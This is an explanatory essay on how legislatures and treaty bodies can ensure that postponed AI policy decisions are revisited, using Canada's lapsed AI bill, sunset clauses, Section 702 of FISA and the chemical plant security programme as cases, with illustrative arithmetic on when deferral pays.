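# How institutions can force postponed decisions about AI to be revisited

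## What keeps a postponed AI decision open, and why does it often lapse?

Governments, treaty bodies and artificial intelligence (AI) companies often postpone decisions about AI, hoping to know more later. Evidence about a new AI system tends to arrive after people have started using it, and a rule made before the evidence arrives may be the wrong one. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American states make AI policy, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review. Lawmakers can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

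Postponing a decision answers the dilemma only if someone returns to the question while the answer can still change. Lawmakers and treaty drafters can prompt this with devices such as expiry dates, compulsory reviews and standing bodies with a mandate to decide, most of which are much older than AI. Canada's attempt at a general AI law is a well-documented case of what can happen without such a device.

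### Canada's AI bill, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as one of three acts in Bill C-27; the other two dealt with consumer privacy. Developers and operators of "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose key information, or face fines and criminal charges. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced these duties. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) traces what happened next. A House of Commons committee began studying the bill in April 2023. It heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs, many of which complained that the duties were vague and that officials had drafted them mostly in private with industry representatives. The government proposed amendments in November 2023, but the bill remained in committee through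 2024.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would step down once his party had a new leader. At his request the Governor General prorogued Parliament, ending the session without calling an election. The committee was still going through C-27 clause by clause, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. C-27 and the rest of the government's unfinished business lapsed with the session, so AIDA never reached a final vote. Mazereeuw (2025), in *Legislation off life support*, counted twenty-five government bills before the House that lapsed.

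When prorogation ends a session of Parliament, whether an unfinished bill lapses by default depends on who sponsored it. A government bill that has not received royal assent (the formal approval that turns a bill into law) ceases to exist, according to *Prorogation* (Office of the Speaker of the House of Commons, 2025). To revive it, ministers must introduce it again as a new bill, or the House must pass a motion to reinstate it. Bills sponsored by individual members come back automatically. If a member's bill had reached committee, it returns to the same committee, which then has 60 sitting days to report on it under the rules in the House of Commons' *Private Members' Business*.

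A motion to reinstate C-27 needed support from opposition parties, which were trying to bring the government down, as CTV News noted in *With the House of Commons prorogued*. Parliament was due back on 24 March 2025, but according to Wagner (2025), a lawyer at Gowling WLG, the election was called on 23 March, for a vote on 28 April, before any motion could be moved. Nothing carries over from one Parliament to the next, so even the automatic route had closed.

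Attard-Frost, writing in January 2025, expected a Conservative government that would regulate AI more lightly. The Liberals, who had written AIDA, won instead under Mark Carney, yet they did not revive the bill. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, said that the bill was "not gone" but that the government had to re-examine it. Global News, in *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025), also quoted him as wanting to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Later that month he told The Logic (2025) that the government would not reintroduce AIDA wholesale and was considering which parts to revive. In June 2026 the Prime Minister's Office (2026) launched a national AI strategy that promised new legislation over five years. The law firm Fasken noted in *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) that the strategy contained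 no new general AI statute. Lawyers who spoke to Mach (2026), for *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, expected the government to spread its AI safeguards over several laws.

Parts of the old agenda did return. The government introduced a new privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026, about seventeen months after C-27 lapsed. It is the third attempt at private-sector privacy reform since 2020 and was still at second reading on 16 November 2026 (McCarthy Tétrault, *Bill C-36 And The Workplace*, 2026). An online harms bill lapsed in 2021, and Fasken (2025) lists its successor among the bills that lapsed in January 2025. A digital safety bill, C-34, followed in 2026 and would put duties on the companies behind AI chatbots.

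A mass shooting pushed AI up the agenda again that autumn. In February 2026 a shooter had killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, and in September media reports suggested that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had coached her. Carney then said Parliament would address AI safety in the current session, though CityNews, in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), could not establish whether he meant C-34 or something new.

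The lapse was not entirely a loss. Many of the people who gave evidence on AIDA thought it a bad bill, and the Canadian Union of Public Employees called the framework "deeply flawed" even after the amendments. The justice minister's office holds that existing criminal law applies to technology companies as it does to any other, and Robert Diab, a law professor interviewed by CityNews, thinks that existing offences together with C-34 would be adequate. But the bill lapsed without Parliament weighing these arguments and voting on them.

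### Waiting, failing to decide, and being overtaken

From outside, a country that has decided to wait looks just like one that has failed to decide, because neither has a law. A country where events have already settled the question, but the legislature hasn't yet noticed, can look the same for a while. The three situations call for different responses, and the first two both occurred in AIDA's history.

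Deciding to wait is a choice that someone can be held to. AIDA's drafters chose to wait on the bill's most important term, "high-impact", which they left undefined and planned to define by regulation. The law firm McMillan set out the official timetable: six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the drafts and three more before the rules took effect, or about two years from royal assent. Whatever its merits, the plan made someone responsible and put the steps in order. Gaikwad and colleagues would call it a handoff, in which a commitment in one document depends on a later document to give it force. They warn that the later document may not exist yet.

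When institutions fail to decide, no one in particular is responsible for the result. No one in Ottawa chose in 2024 to leave Canada without an AI act. It happened because the committee had not finished its work when the session ended. By June 2026 the government had a policy of targeted laws that fit the lack of an act. After a decision lapses, ministers often end up defending an outcome that nobody chose.

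Events can also overtake a decision that a legislature has postponed. In the United States, Congress has not enacted a law to override state rules on AI, and the number of state AI laws has grown from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, by the count that Gaikwad and colleagues cite. Congress may still act, but it would now be overriding many laws that people and firms rely on, whereas in 2016 there was almost nothing to override.

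The research organisation Forethought describes a more extreme case in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). If AI led to very rapid industrial growth, a single country or company might seize enough resources in space to outgrow everyone else. Forethought suspects that the relevant governments do not seriously discuss existing proposals for governing this because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. If they are wrong, the first country or company to expand there will have made the decision before governments take it up.

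A quick way to tell a postponed decision from a failure to decide is to ask who will decide, what makes the decision due, and what happens if they miss it. There were answers to the first two questions for AIDA's missing definition, but none for the bill as a whole, which was stuck in committee.

### Terms and mechanisms

A *deferred decision* means a choice that a body with the power to make it has deliberately left for later. The *trigger* is the date, measured threshold or event that makes the decision due. The *default outcome* is what happens if nobody decides by then: a rule expires, a rule continues, or events settle the matter. *Lapse by default* occurs when the default outcome takes hold without anyone having chosen it, as happened with C-27.

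*Lock-in* is a stronger condition. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) takes its definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run; afterwards, a much smaller set of outcomes remains likely. A feature can therefore be locked in even if people could physically change it, as long as they very probably won't. A lapsed bill is far from locked in, since Canada could pass an AI act next year. Lock-in matters because some decisions have to be made before it happens, whatever date a statute gives, and because advanced AI might be able to enforce a rule indefinitely.

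Two probabilities describe how good a deferral is. The *revisit probability*, q, is the chance that someone revisits the decision while it can still be changed. *Later accuracy*, a, is the chance that the later decision-maker picks the right option. People who argue for waiting usually talk about a. The five mechanisms below mostly affect q, and lawmakers or negotiators could apply each of them now to at least one open question in AI policy.

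- A *sunset clause* ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. One candidate is any law on what rights, if any, AI systems should have. Forethought names this among the choices that people do not yet have the wisdom to settle, and would make commitments about it explicitly temporary.
- A *mandatory review clause* creates a duty to evaluate a rule by a date or after an event, while the rule stays in force. Such a clause could cover whether a government agency must tell people that AI influenced a decision about them. American federal policy added that duty in 2024 and removed it in April 2025.
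- A *staged commitment* is an undertaking in steps, where the parties must settle each step before the next begins; its close relative, the *if-then commitment*, is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or risk appears. The live question is what evidence should oblige the leading AI companies to slow down, now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have said that the industry needs to pace itself, as CityNews reported in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).
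- A *reserved amendment procedure* is a special route, held by a named body under its own voting rule, for changing specified parts of a law or treaty. Suppose that several countries built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) in a joint project. Who could change the principles that the system follows? Forethought thinks the obvious arrangement would give the last word to the project's governing board.
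- A *decision forum* is a body with the standing, members and mandate to take the deferred decision. Carney has called for a "technology stability board" along the lines of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September 2026, but Narcity, in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, noted that nobody had yet launched or announced such a body.

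### What a postponement is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on q. The numbers are an illustration; nobody has measured them for any real AI decision.

Suppose that a government must choose between two options, and that the right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. If it decides now, it will be right 60% of the time, so deciding now is worth 60. If it defers and someone does return to the question, that later decision-maker is right with probability a, and the delay costs 10. A decision taken later is therefore worth 100a − 10. If nobody returns, the matter lapses, and a lapse is worth 20. Deferring is then worth

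q(100a − 10) + 20(1 − q).

Deferring beats deciding now when this comes to more than 60. Collect the terms in q and the condition becomes q(100a − 30) > 40, or

q > 40 / (100a − 30).

| Later accuracy (a) | Worth of a decision taken later | Deferring pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 or less | 60 or less | never |

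Even if the later decision-maker is certain to be right, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of returning to the decision is better than about 57%. The row for 0.8 is perhaps more realistic. Being right 80% of the time instead of 60% is a big improvement in judgement, but it justifies waiting only if the chance of a return is better than four in five. At 0.7, the gain in accuracy exactly offsets the loss from delay, so any risk of a lapse makes waiting the worse choice.

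A four-in-five chance of return is a demanding standard for a political process, because a return usually needs several steps to succeed in a row. If three independent steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all three happen is about 51%, which is too low even for the infallible decision-maker in the top row. C-27 had more than three steps left when the session ended: the rest of the committee's work, the remaining votes in the House, the Senate, royal assent, and then two years of work on regulations.

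If a lapse is worth L instead of 20, the threshold becomes (60 − L) / (100a − 10 − L). With a at 0.8, a harmless lapse worth 50 lowers the required q to 0.5, and a worthless one raises it to 0.86. Much of the disagreement about AIDA was about L. Someone who thinks ordinary criminal law handles AI companies well enough has less reason to worry about a lapse, and the union that found the bill deeply flawed may have preferred a lapse to enactment. The case for waiting also depends on how likely the government's present choice is to be right. A government that is already right 90% of the time has no reason to wait, because even a perfect later decision is worth only 90 after the loss from delay.

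The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to decide now and still revisit the decision later. The government could adopt its best guess, worth 60 if nobody revisits it, and a later decision-maker could replace it without loss. With a = 0.8 and q = 0.5, this option is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70, while deferring is worth 45. This is a simple version of the case for temporary rules, and it depends on the optimistic assumption that adopting a rule today does not make it harder to change later.

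The classic argument for waiting comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who must decide whether to irreversibly develop wild land, knowing that better information about the land's value will arrive in the next period. They showed that the planner should develop less now than a simple comparison of expected benefits would suggest, even if the planner does not mind risk, because developing now gives up the chance to act on the later information. Economists call the value of that chance "option value"; Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value".

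In the illustration, option value is the net gain from deferring when q equals 1. With a at 0.8, deferring is worth 70 against 60, a gain of 10. If q falls to one half, deferring is worth 45, a loss of 15. The later information is just as good, but half the time nobody uses it. Arrow and Fisher did not need to account for this, because their planner is a single decision-maker who is certain to be there in the second period. A legislature may have a different majority by then, or may not be sitting at all, as in Ottawa in March 2025.

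Their result also depends on which choice is the irreversible one. The wild land stays wild if the planner does nothing, so waiting keeps both options open. In AI policy, doing nothing often lets the irreversible change happen. In the space example, the United States already has a very permissive stance towards private extraction of space resources, so a government that merely puts off the talks leaves the land-grab open. Keeping the options open would take action, such as a temporary ban or an agreement that no one will claim resources without the consent of others. Forethought advises delaying the *events* that could force the world onto one path. In a fast-moving field, that often requires making decisions promptly, though the advice is easily mistaken for a call to delay them.

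### Why the later decision often fails to arrive

Few direct measurements of q exist. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements. The figure may understate compliance, since some agencies could have complied without leaving a public record. But these were binding duties on existing agencies, which should be more likely to act than a future legislature left to take up a decision on its own initiative. Two theoretical results and some experience with constitutions suggest why a low figure is unsurprising.

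In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled an agenda-setter who makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the voters refuse, the status quo applies, which in the model is a fallback level of public spending. The same logic can be applied to AI rules ranked by strictness from 0 to 10. If the present law is at 2 and the lawmaker with the deciding vote prefers 5, she will accept anything closer to 5 than the present law is, so a setter who wants 8 can get almost 8. If the present law were at 4, the same setter could get no more than 6. The worse the status quo looks to the deciding voter, the more the setter can extract.

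Now suppose the law stands at 4, the deciding lawmaker still wants 5, and the setter wants 3. Every change the deciding lawmaker would accept moves the law further from what the setter wants, so the setter proposes nothing. A majority would support a somewhat stricter law but never gets to vote on one.

This model fits Canada after the 2025 election reasonably well. The cabinet decides which government bills come forward, and its AI minister had said that he wanted less emphasis on regulation and that going it alone would be a "waste of time". We can't know whether the new House would have passed an improved AIDA, because no such bill was put to a vote. The model is a simplification, since individual members can also sponsor bills, though without the government's control over the timetable. For a deferred decision to lead to action, a later majority is not enough, because whoever controls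 the agenda at the time must also prefer some change to none.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter and voters interact only once. Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper's *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016) models repeated bargaining, in which the parties' preferences change with circumstances and their last agreement stays in force until they agree on something else. Each party must therefore consider both an offer's immediate effect and how it would affect that party's position in the next round.

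An invented example shows how this can block even a popular measure. After a serious AI accident, two parties both want strict licensing while the danger lasts. Once the danger is over, one expects to want the licences gone and the other expects to want to keep them, and neither can change the law without the other. The first party would gain 10 from strict rules during the emergency and lose 3 a year from them for the next four years. The total loss of 12 exceeds the gain, so it refuses the rules, even though both parties agree the emergency requires them.

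Dziuda and Loeper prove a general version. When today's agreement becomes tomorrow's default, parties with almost identical preferences can behave as if they disagreed sharply, and if they care enough about the future, negotiation can break down completely. An automatic sunset, which returns the parties to a fixed starting point each time, leaves them better off under fairly mild conditions. The value of 70 for the provisional course in the arithmetic above assumed that the rule could be replaced without difficulty. A party that doubts the replacement will ever happen has good reason to block the provisional rule as well.

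Some of the resistance to slowing AI development in September 2026 was of this kind. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, objected that the calls came from the leading companies, which would keep their lead if everyone behind them slowed down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned against a few Silicon Valley firms "trying to pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez also thinks that people overstate the danger, so his objection is partly about risk. But both men were concerned about who would be ahead after a slowdown, and a better estimate of the risk would not resolve that concern.

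Constitutions have the longest record of deliberate postponement. In *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011), Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg studied "by law" clauses, in which a constitution's drafters name a subject and leave the substance to ordinary legislation. They found that these clauses are common and explained their use by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time, bargaining and goodwill that drafters use up in reaching agreement. Error costs are the harm to a country if the drafters entrench a mistake. Where both are high, it makes sense to leave the matter to a later legislature.

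Drafters tend to postpone the subjects on which agreement is hardest, and time does not always make agreement easier. The later legislature faces the same disagreement without a constitutional convention's pressure to finish its text. So the revisit probability, q, should be lower for deferred questions than for legislative business in general, because drafters have already settled most of the easy questions.

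A "by law" clause is at least part of a constitution in force, and citizens can point to the missing law. AIDA's deferral was in a bill that had not yet passed. The two-year timetable for defining "high-impact" systems was to run from royal assent, which required Parliament to pass the bill first. Parliament never did, so the two years never began.

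## Do sunset clauses make lawmakers decide again?

Canada's AI bill lapsed by default. A sunset clause makes a law already in force lapse by default too, on a set date, unless legislators vote to renew it. Supporters hope the date will bring legislators back to the question with better evidence than they had the first time. Legislators may instead renew the law with little thought, or fail to renew a law that most of them want.

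The value of a sunset clause depends on how often each of these happens. Take again a government whose first choice of rule is worth 60 on average. If legislators renew the rule without reconsidering it, it is still worth 60. If they reconsider it properly, and are right 80% of the time, the result is worth 80. If the rule lapses against the wishes of most of them, the result is worth 20. Call the chance of proper reconsideration r and the chance of an unwanted lapse l. A rule with a sunset clause is then worth

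80r + 20l + 60(1 − r − l) = 60 + 20r − 40l.

A permanent rule that nobody revisits is worth 60, so adding a sunset clause is better only if r, the chance of proper reconsideration, is more than twice l, the chance of an unwanted lapse. Suppose the clause brings proper reconsideration half the time. The rule is then worth 66 if the chance of an unwanted lapse is one in ten, but 58 if it is three in ten, in which case a permanent rule would have been better. Legislators also return to permanent laws now and then, so only the extra reconsideration counts in the clause's favour. These numbers are invented, but the loss when a decent rule lapses will often be larger than the gain from improving it, and in those cases a sunset clause has to produce a good deal of real reconsideration to be worthwhile.

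### The parts of a sunset clause

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), one of the main academic treatments of the subject, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen defines temporary statutes by a clause that ends legal authority on a stated date. He notes that they take up a significant part of the US Congress's agenda. McKinley's *Sunrises without Sunsets*, an article from the mid-1990s, defines a sunset law as one that requires periodic review of the reasons for having a law or agency. A law can meet Gersen's definition but not McKinley's, because it can have an end date without requiring a review.

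The simplest sunset clause ends the law automatically, which suits emergency powers in a pandemic or after a natural disaster. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* sets out the choices that more elaborate clauses involve. Drafters must choose the length of the term, the criteria for renewal and the vote needed to renew, and say whether renewal starts another term or makes the law permanent.

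The length of a law's term limits how much lawmakers can learn before it expires. Suppose a state law requires AI developers to publish safety tests from January 2027 and expires after two years. The agency needs six months to write guidance, and the first reports arrive at the end of 2027. Legislators then have only one round of reports when they decide in 2028 whether to renew the law. A five-year term would give them better evidence, but by then the law may cover a kind of system that is no longer sold.

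Someone has to apply the criteria for them to be useful, and Frazier suggests that university centres for AI law could act as independent evaluators and publish assessments before each vote. He also warns that a vague sunset clause leaves companies unsure whether a law will survive, and so how far to change their operations to comply with it.

Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster in the US Senate, so a temporary law has to win 60 votes again at every renewal. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, a law that needs five renewals has only a 59% chance of surviving, even if its support never falls.

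Lawmakers can also use a renewal to remove the end date. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, gave sixteen surveillance provisions an end date. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent, so it no longer had to revisit them.

Frazier's list leaves out transition rules, which settle what happens to orders, inspections or permits that began under the law before it expired. These rules greatly affect how much harm a lapse does.

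### The case for expiry in AI law

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that lawmakers are more likely to err by acting rashly on AI than by waiting too long. Once a statute is in force, companies build compliance departments around it, and those departments come to favor keeping it, so a bad rule tends to stay. Their example is using computing power to measure risk. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act tied some duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models to pass the threshold than the drafters intended.

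A sunset clause shifts the burden of proof to a rule's supporters. If a rule "expires by default", they need evidence to renew it, so supporters of compulsory audits, for example, have to show that audits reduce harm. If the rule is permanent, its opponents have to assemble a majority to remove it. Frazier gives the example of an American rule that requires truck drivers to set out warning triangles when they stop. The rule is hard to apply to a driverless truck, and regulators have yet to approve the obvious replacement, warning lights on the truck itself.

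Dickinson and Frazier pair sunset clauses with the *sunrise clause*, which delays a law's start until specified conditions are met. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier describes it as a checklist: whether the agency has staff and money, whether it has consulted the companies concerned, and whether those companies understand what compliance requires. As a warning, he cites California's privacy agency, which fell so far behind in writing rules under a 2020 privacy law that a court postponed their enforcement. Colorado and some other states also use "sunrise" for an older kind of review, which considers whether an occupation needs licensing at all.

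Opponents who failed to defeat a law can use a sunrise clause to stop it from starting, a weakness that Frazier does not address. Because the legislature controls the agency's budget, they can decline to fund the staff on the checklist. If the clause has no final date, the law by default never takes effect. Colorado and the European Union have both postponed the start of AI laws by amending them, which at least required a vote. A safer clause would set a date when the law takes effect even if the checklist is incomplete, unless the legislature votes for more time.

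Dickinson and Frazier argue for these devices but doubt that American legislators will use them well. Reviewing a law means paying for evaluators, commissioning studies and defending revisions that look like backtracking, while elections reward visible action. They would rather leave most AI disputes to courts applying general principles of liability, with narrow temporary statutes to fill the gaps. Their argument implies that r, the chance of proper reconsideration, is low, and older sunset laws offer some evidence on this.

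### The American states and Australia

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976. The law ended agencies such as licensing boards on a set date unless the legislature continued them after a review. Within about five years, 36 states had some version. Richard Kearney, who surveyed the states for *Public Administration Review* in 1990, found that roughly a dozen had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took legislators a lot of time, and few led them to abolish anything important.

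Texas kept its sunset law and created the Sunset Advisory Commission to carry it out. The commission has ten legislators, two members of the public and a permanent staff. It reviews about 130 agencies, each roughly every twelve years. The staff publish a report, and the commission holds a hearing and votes on recommendations, which go into a bill that the legislature must pass for the agency to continue. Texas has abolished or merged roughly ninety agencies this way since the late 1970s. Most reviews end with changes to the agency and a new term, as they should if the reviews work and most agencies are useful.

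Even in Texas, an agency's expiry date can become a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes. In 2017 a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and several other agencies failed in the regular session. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had used it as leverage to get a special session on other matters, including a bill on which toilets transgender people could use. Governor Greg Abbott called the session, and the legislature continued the agencies but did not pass the toilet bill. The medical board's merits played little part in the dispute.

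Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a statistical study of state sunset laws that he and T. Jones published in 2025. They found the most consistent gains where the laws applied to agencies, though the size and durability of those gains varied a good deal between states. Laws that put end dates on individual rules helped only where legislators exercised real oversight and rules lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise, Quandt writes, the dates become "symbolic deadlines". These findings are associations, which may arise partly because states that take reviews seriously are better governed in other ways.

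In Australia, most federal regulations and similar instruments expire after about ten years under the Legislation Act 2003. Well before they expire, the government publishes a list of them, and the responsible department then lets each one lapse or writes a new version. The Attorney-General can grant a short deferral, or align the expiry dates of related instruments so that a department can review them together. The Act required a review of these provisions in 2017, and the reviewing committee recommended keeping them with modest changes.

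Australia's scheme seems to run more smoothly than sunsets in the US Congress, probably in part because of who has to act. In Australia, the department that wants a regulation can usually remake it, though parliament can veto it. In the US, a law's supporters must persuade both chambers and the president to pass it again. An AI rule written by an agency, such as a technical standard for testing, could expire as Australian regulations do with little risk of being lost by accident, but the risk would be much greater if the same rule were in a federal statute.

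### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the longest-running American example with a bearing on AI policy. It lets intelligence agencies obtain the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. The targets also write to Americans, so the agencies collect some Americans' messages, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search without a warrant.

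Congress first passed a stopgap law in August 2007, which was due to last 180 days and expired in February 2008. In July 2008, it enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) with an end date. Every renewal has set a new end date, and Congress has generally used renewals to amend the section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

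The amendments have been substantial, with some tightening the law and others widening it. In 2024 Congress ended the collection of messages that merely mention a target and required closer supervision when the FBI searches for information about politicians or journalists. It also required more kinds of companies to assist and added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects. A proposal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The renewal ran for only two years, so the losing side would soon have another chance.

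FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to figures collected in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The intelligence director's office called the 2025 increase slight, though it was about a third. The end date accounts for some of the earlier fall but not all of it, because the 2024 law turned procedures that the FBI already used into legal requirements.

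Congress failed to pass the next renewal, even after moving the end date from April to 12 June 2026. The House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal to 2029, attaching it to an unrelated bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* reported that Congress had been close to a three-year deal until President Trump said he would put Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, in charge of the intelligence agencies. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, according to WHEE's *House and Senate fail to pass short-term extension of FISA*. Nineteen Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats in voting against it, and the authority expired the next day.

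Collection continued after the lapse because the surveillance court had approved a one-year authorisation in March, and the original statute keeps existing orders in effect until they expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that this one lasts until 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the court can still compel them.

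When the orders run out, the agencies will generally have to seek a separate order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. So the default is a stricter system, and intelligence officials dislike it enough to bargain. That default might not hold, because an end date constrains a government only as far as the government accepts that the power has ended. In early June, two Republican committee chairmen had already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

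By November the dispute was largely about which Congress would decide. Democrats were due to take over both chambers in January 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that some senior Democrats still wanted to renew the law before then. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the law, said he had never felt so close to real reform. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned the administration that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Senator Mark Warner thought renewal in 2026 could succeed only as part of a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups asked leaders to keep the renewal out of the annual defence bill, which would not allow a separate vote on requiring a warrant. Negotiators had not settled the matter as of 18 November.

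This is another example of the agenda control that Romer and Rosenthal modelled. The sunset clause fixed when the authority ended, but party leaders still controlled when a renewal came to a vote and what else was in the bill. Even so, Section 702 is one of the stronger cases for sunset clauses. Legislators changed the law at successive renewals, and when they finally missed the deadline, the transition rule kept this from doing much damage.

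### Renewal by habit

Congress has handled the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 much less well. The Act protects companies from legal liability when they share data about cyber threats with the government and one another. It had a ten-year sunset, which Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) described as a way for legislators to revisit and revise it.

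By autumn 2025 they were making progress on a replacement, but the law lapsed when the government shut down on 1 October, with limited apparent effect on data sharing. Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, and it briefly lapsed again before another extension took it to 30 September. A further stopgap carried it into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Each extension was part of a bill to fund the government, and none settled what the law should become.

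Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws, relies on the Act's protections. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally at risk" without an extension. AI made the law more important after 2015, and the end date gave Congress a chance to consider how the law should change in response, but Congress only extended the existing text for a few months at a time.

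Congress is likely to extend whatever expiring measures it can without reconsidering them, because many deadlines fall at once. *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a law-firm briefing published by The Legal 500, lists the matters that needed action or another extension around 11 December 2026, including government funding, road programmes, parts of the farm bill and several health programmes.

### The chemical plants

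The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required plants holding dangerous chemicals to prepare security plans and submit to inspection. Congress had extended the programme four times with support from both parties. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. Two days before the deadline, a single senator, Rand Paul, blocked a motion to consider the bill, and the Senate left for its summer recess. The programme ended on 28 July (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023).

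Paul argued that companies already had an incentive to protect their chemicals, and offered to let the bill pass if it included an amendment against duplicate federal programmes. In *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023), Axios expected Congress to fix the problem by September. More than three years later the programme had still not returned, largely because of Paul's objection, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

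The effect was immediate because there was no transition rule. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, announced that it could no longer inspect plants or require them to follow their security plans. HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, written from inside the agency a few months later, reported that inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and had found security gaps on more than a third of the visits. At that rate they would have made some 6,400 visits by November 2026. The agency had also been checking about 300 names a day against the government's terrorist watchlist, and some 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals unchecked since July. Nearly all of them were presumably harmless, and the agency had an interest in getting its programme back, but nobody seems to dispute that the checks stopped.

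*After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that these laws continue to affect some behaviour after they expire, if that behaviour does not depend on enforcement. A plant that has built a fence will probably leave it standing. The watchlist check is different because only the government holds the list, and the head of a distributors' association told Axios that private companies could not do it themselves. The Congressional Research Service also reported concern that expertise would decay in both the agency and the companies. Similarly, if an AI law expired, developers might keep their own testing routines, but they would lose any tests that depended on classified information about weapons.

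*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* explains the end of the chemical programme better than the idea that Congress made a considered decision to end it. The paper models renewal and concludes that the outcome depends on the permanent policy that applies when the temporary one ends, and on whether certain key legislators find that policy acceptable. For Section 702 the permanent policy is one order per target, which the intelligence committees dislike. For chemical plants it was no programme at all, which suited Paul well enough that he could wait for his amendment, and the programme's supporters could not find a way round him.

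If the original law had been permanent, Paul would have needed majorities in both chambers to repeal it. Because it had a sunset clause, he could end it just by objecting at the right moment, as long as nobody who controlled the Senate's timetable cared enough to spend several days overcoming his objection. Drafters can reduce this risk, for example by letting the law continue for a year after its end date while the legislature considers renewal, or by guaranteeing a vote that no single member can block.

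### Does repeated expiry invite lobbying?

In *Lasting legislation*, the law professor Rebecca Kysar (2011) argues that temporary statutes lack the benefits their supporters claim and damage the political process. She doubts that these statutes give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She also argues that each approaching end date invites lobbying, because interest groups must pay again to keep what they have and legislators can sell them the renewal.

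A permanent law is worth more to a lobbyist than a temporary one, so making a law expire repeatedly spreads out lobbying payments without raising the maximum total. Suppose a law is worth 10 a year to an industry over ten years. The industry would spend up to 100 to obtain it permanently. With a two-year sunset, it would spend up to 20 on each of five occasions, which also comes to 100.

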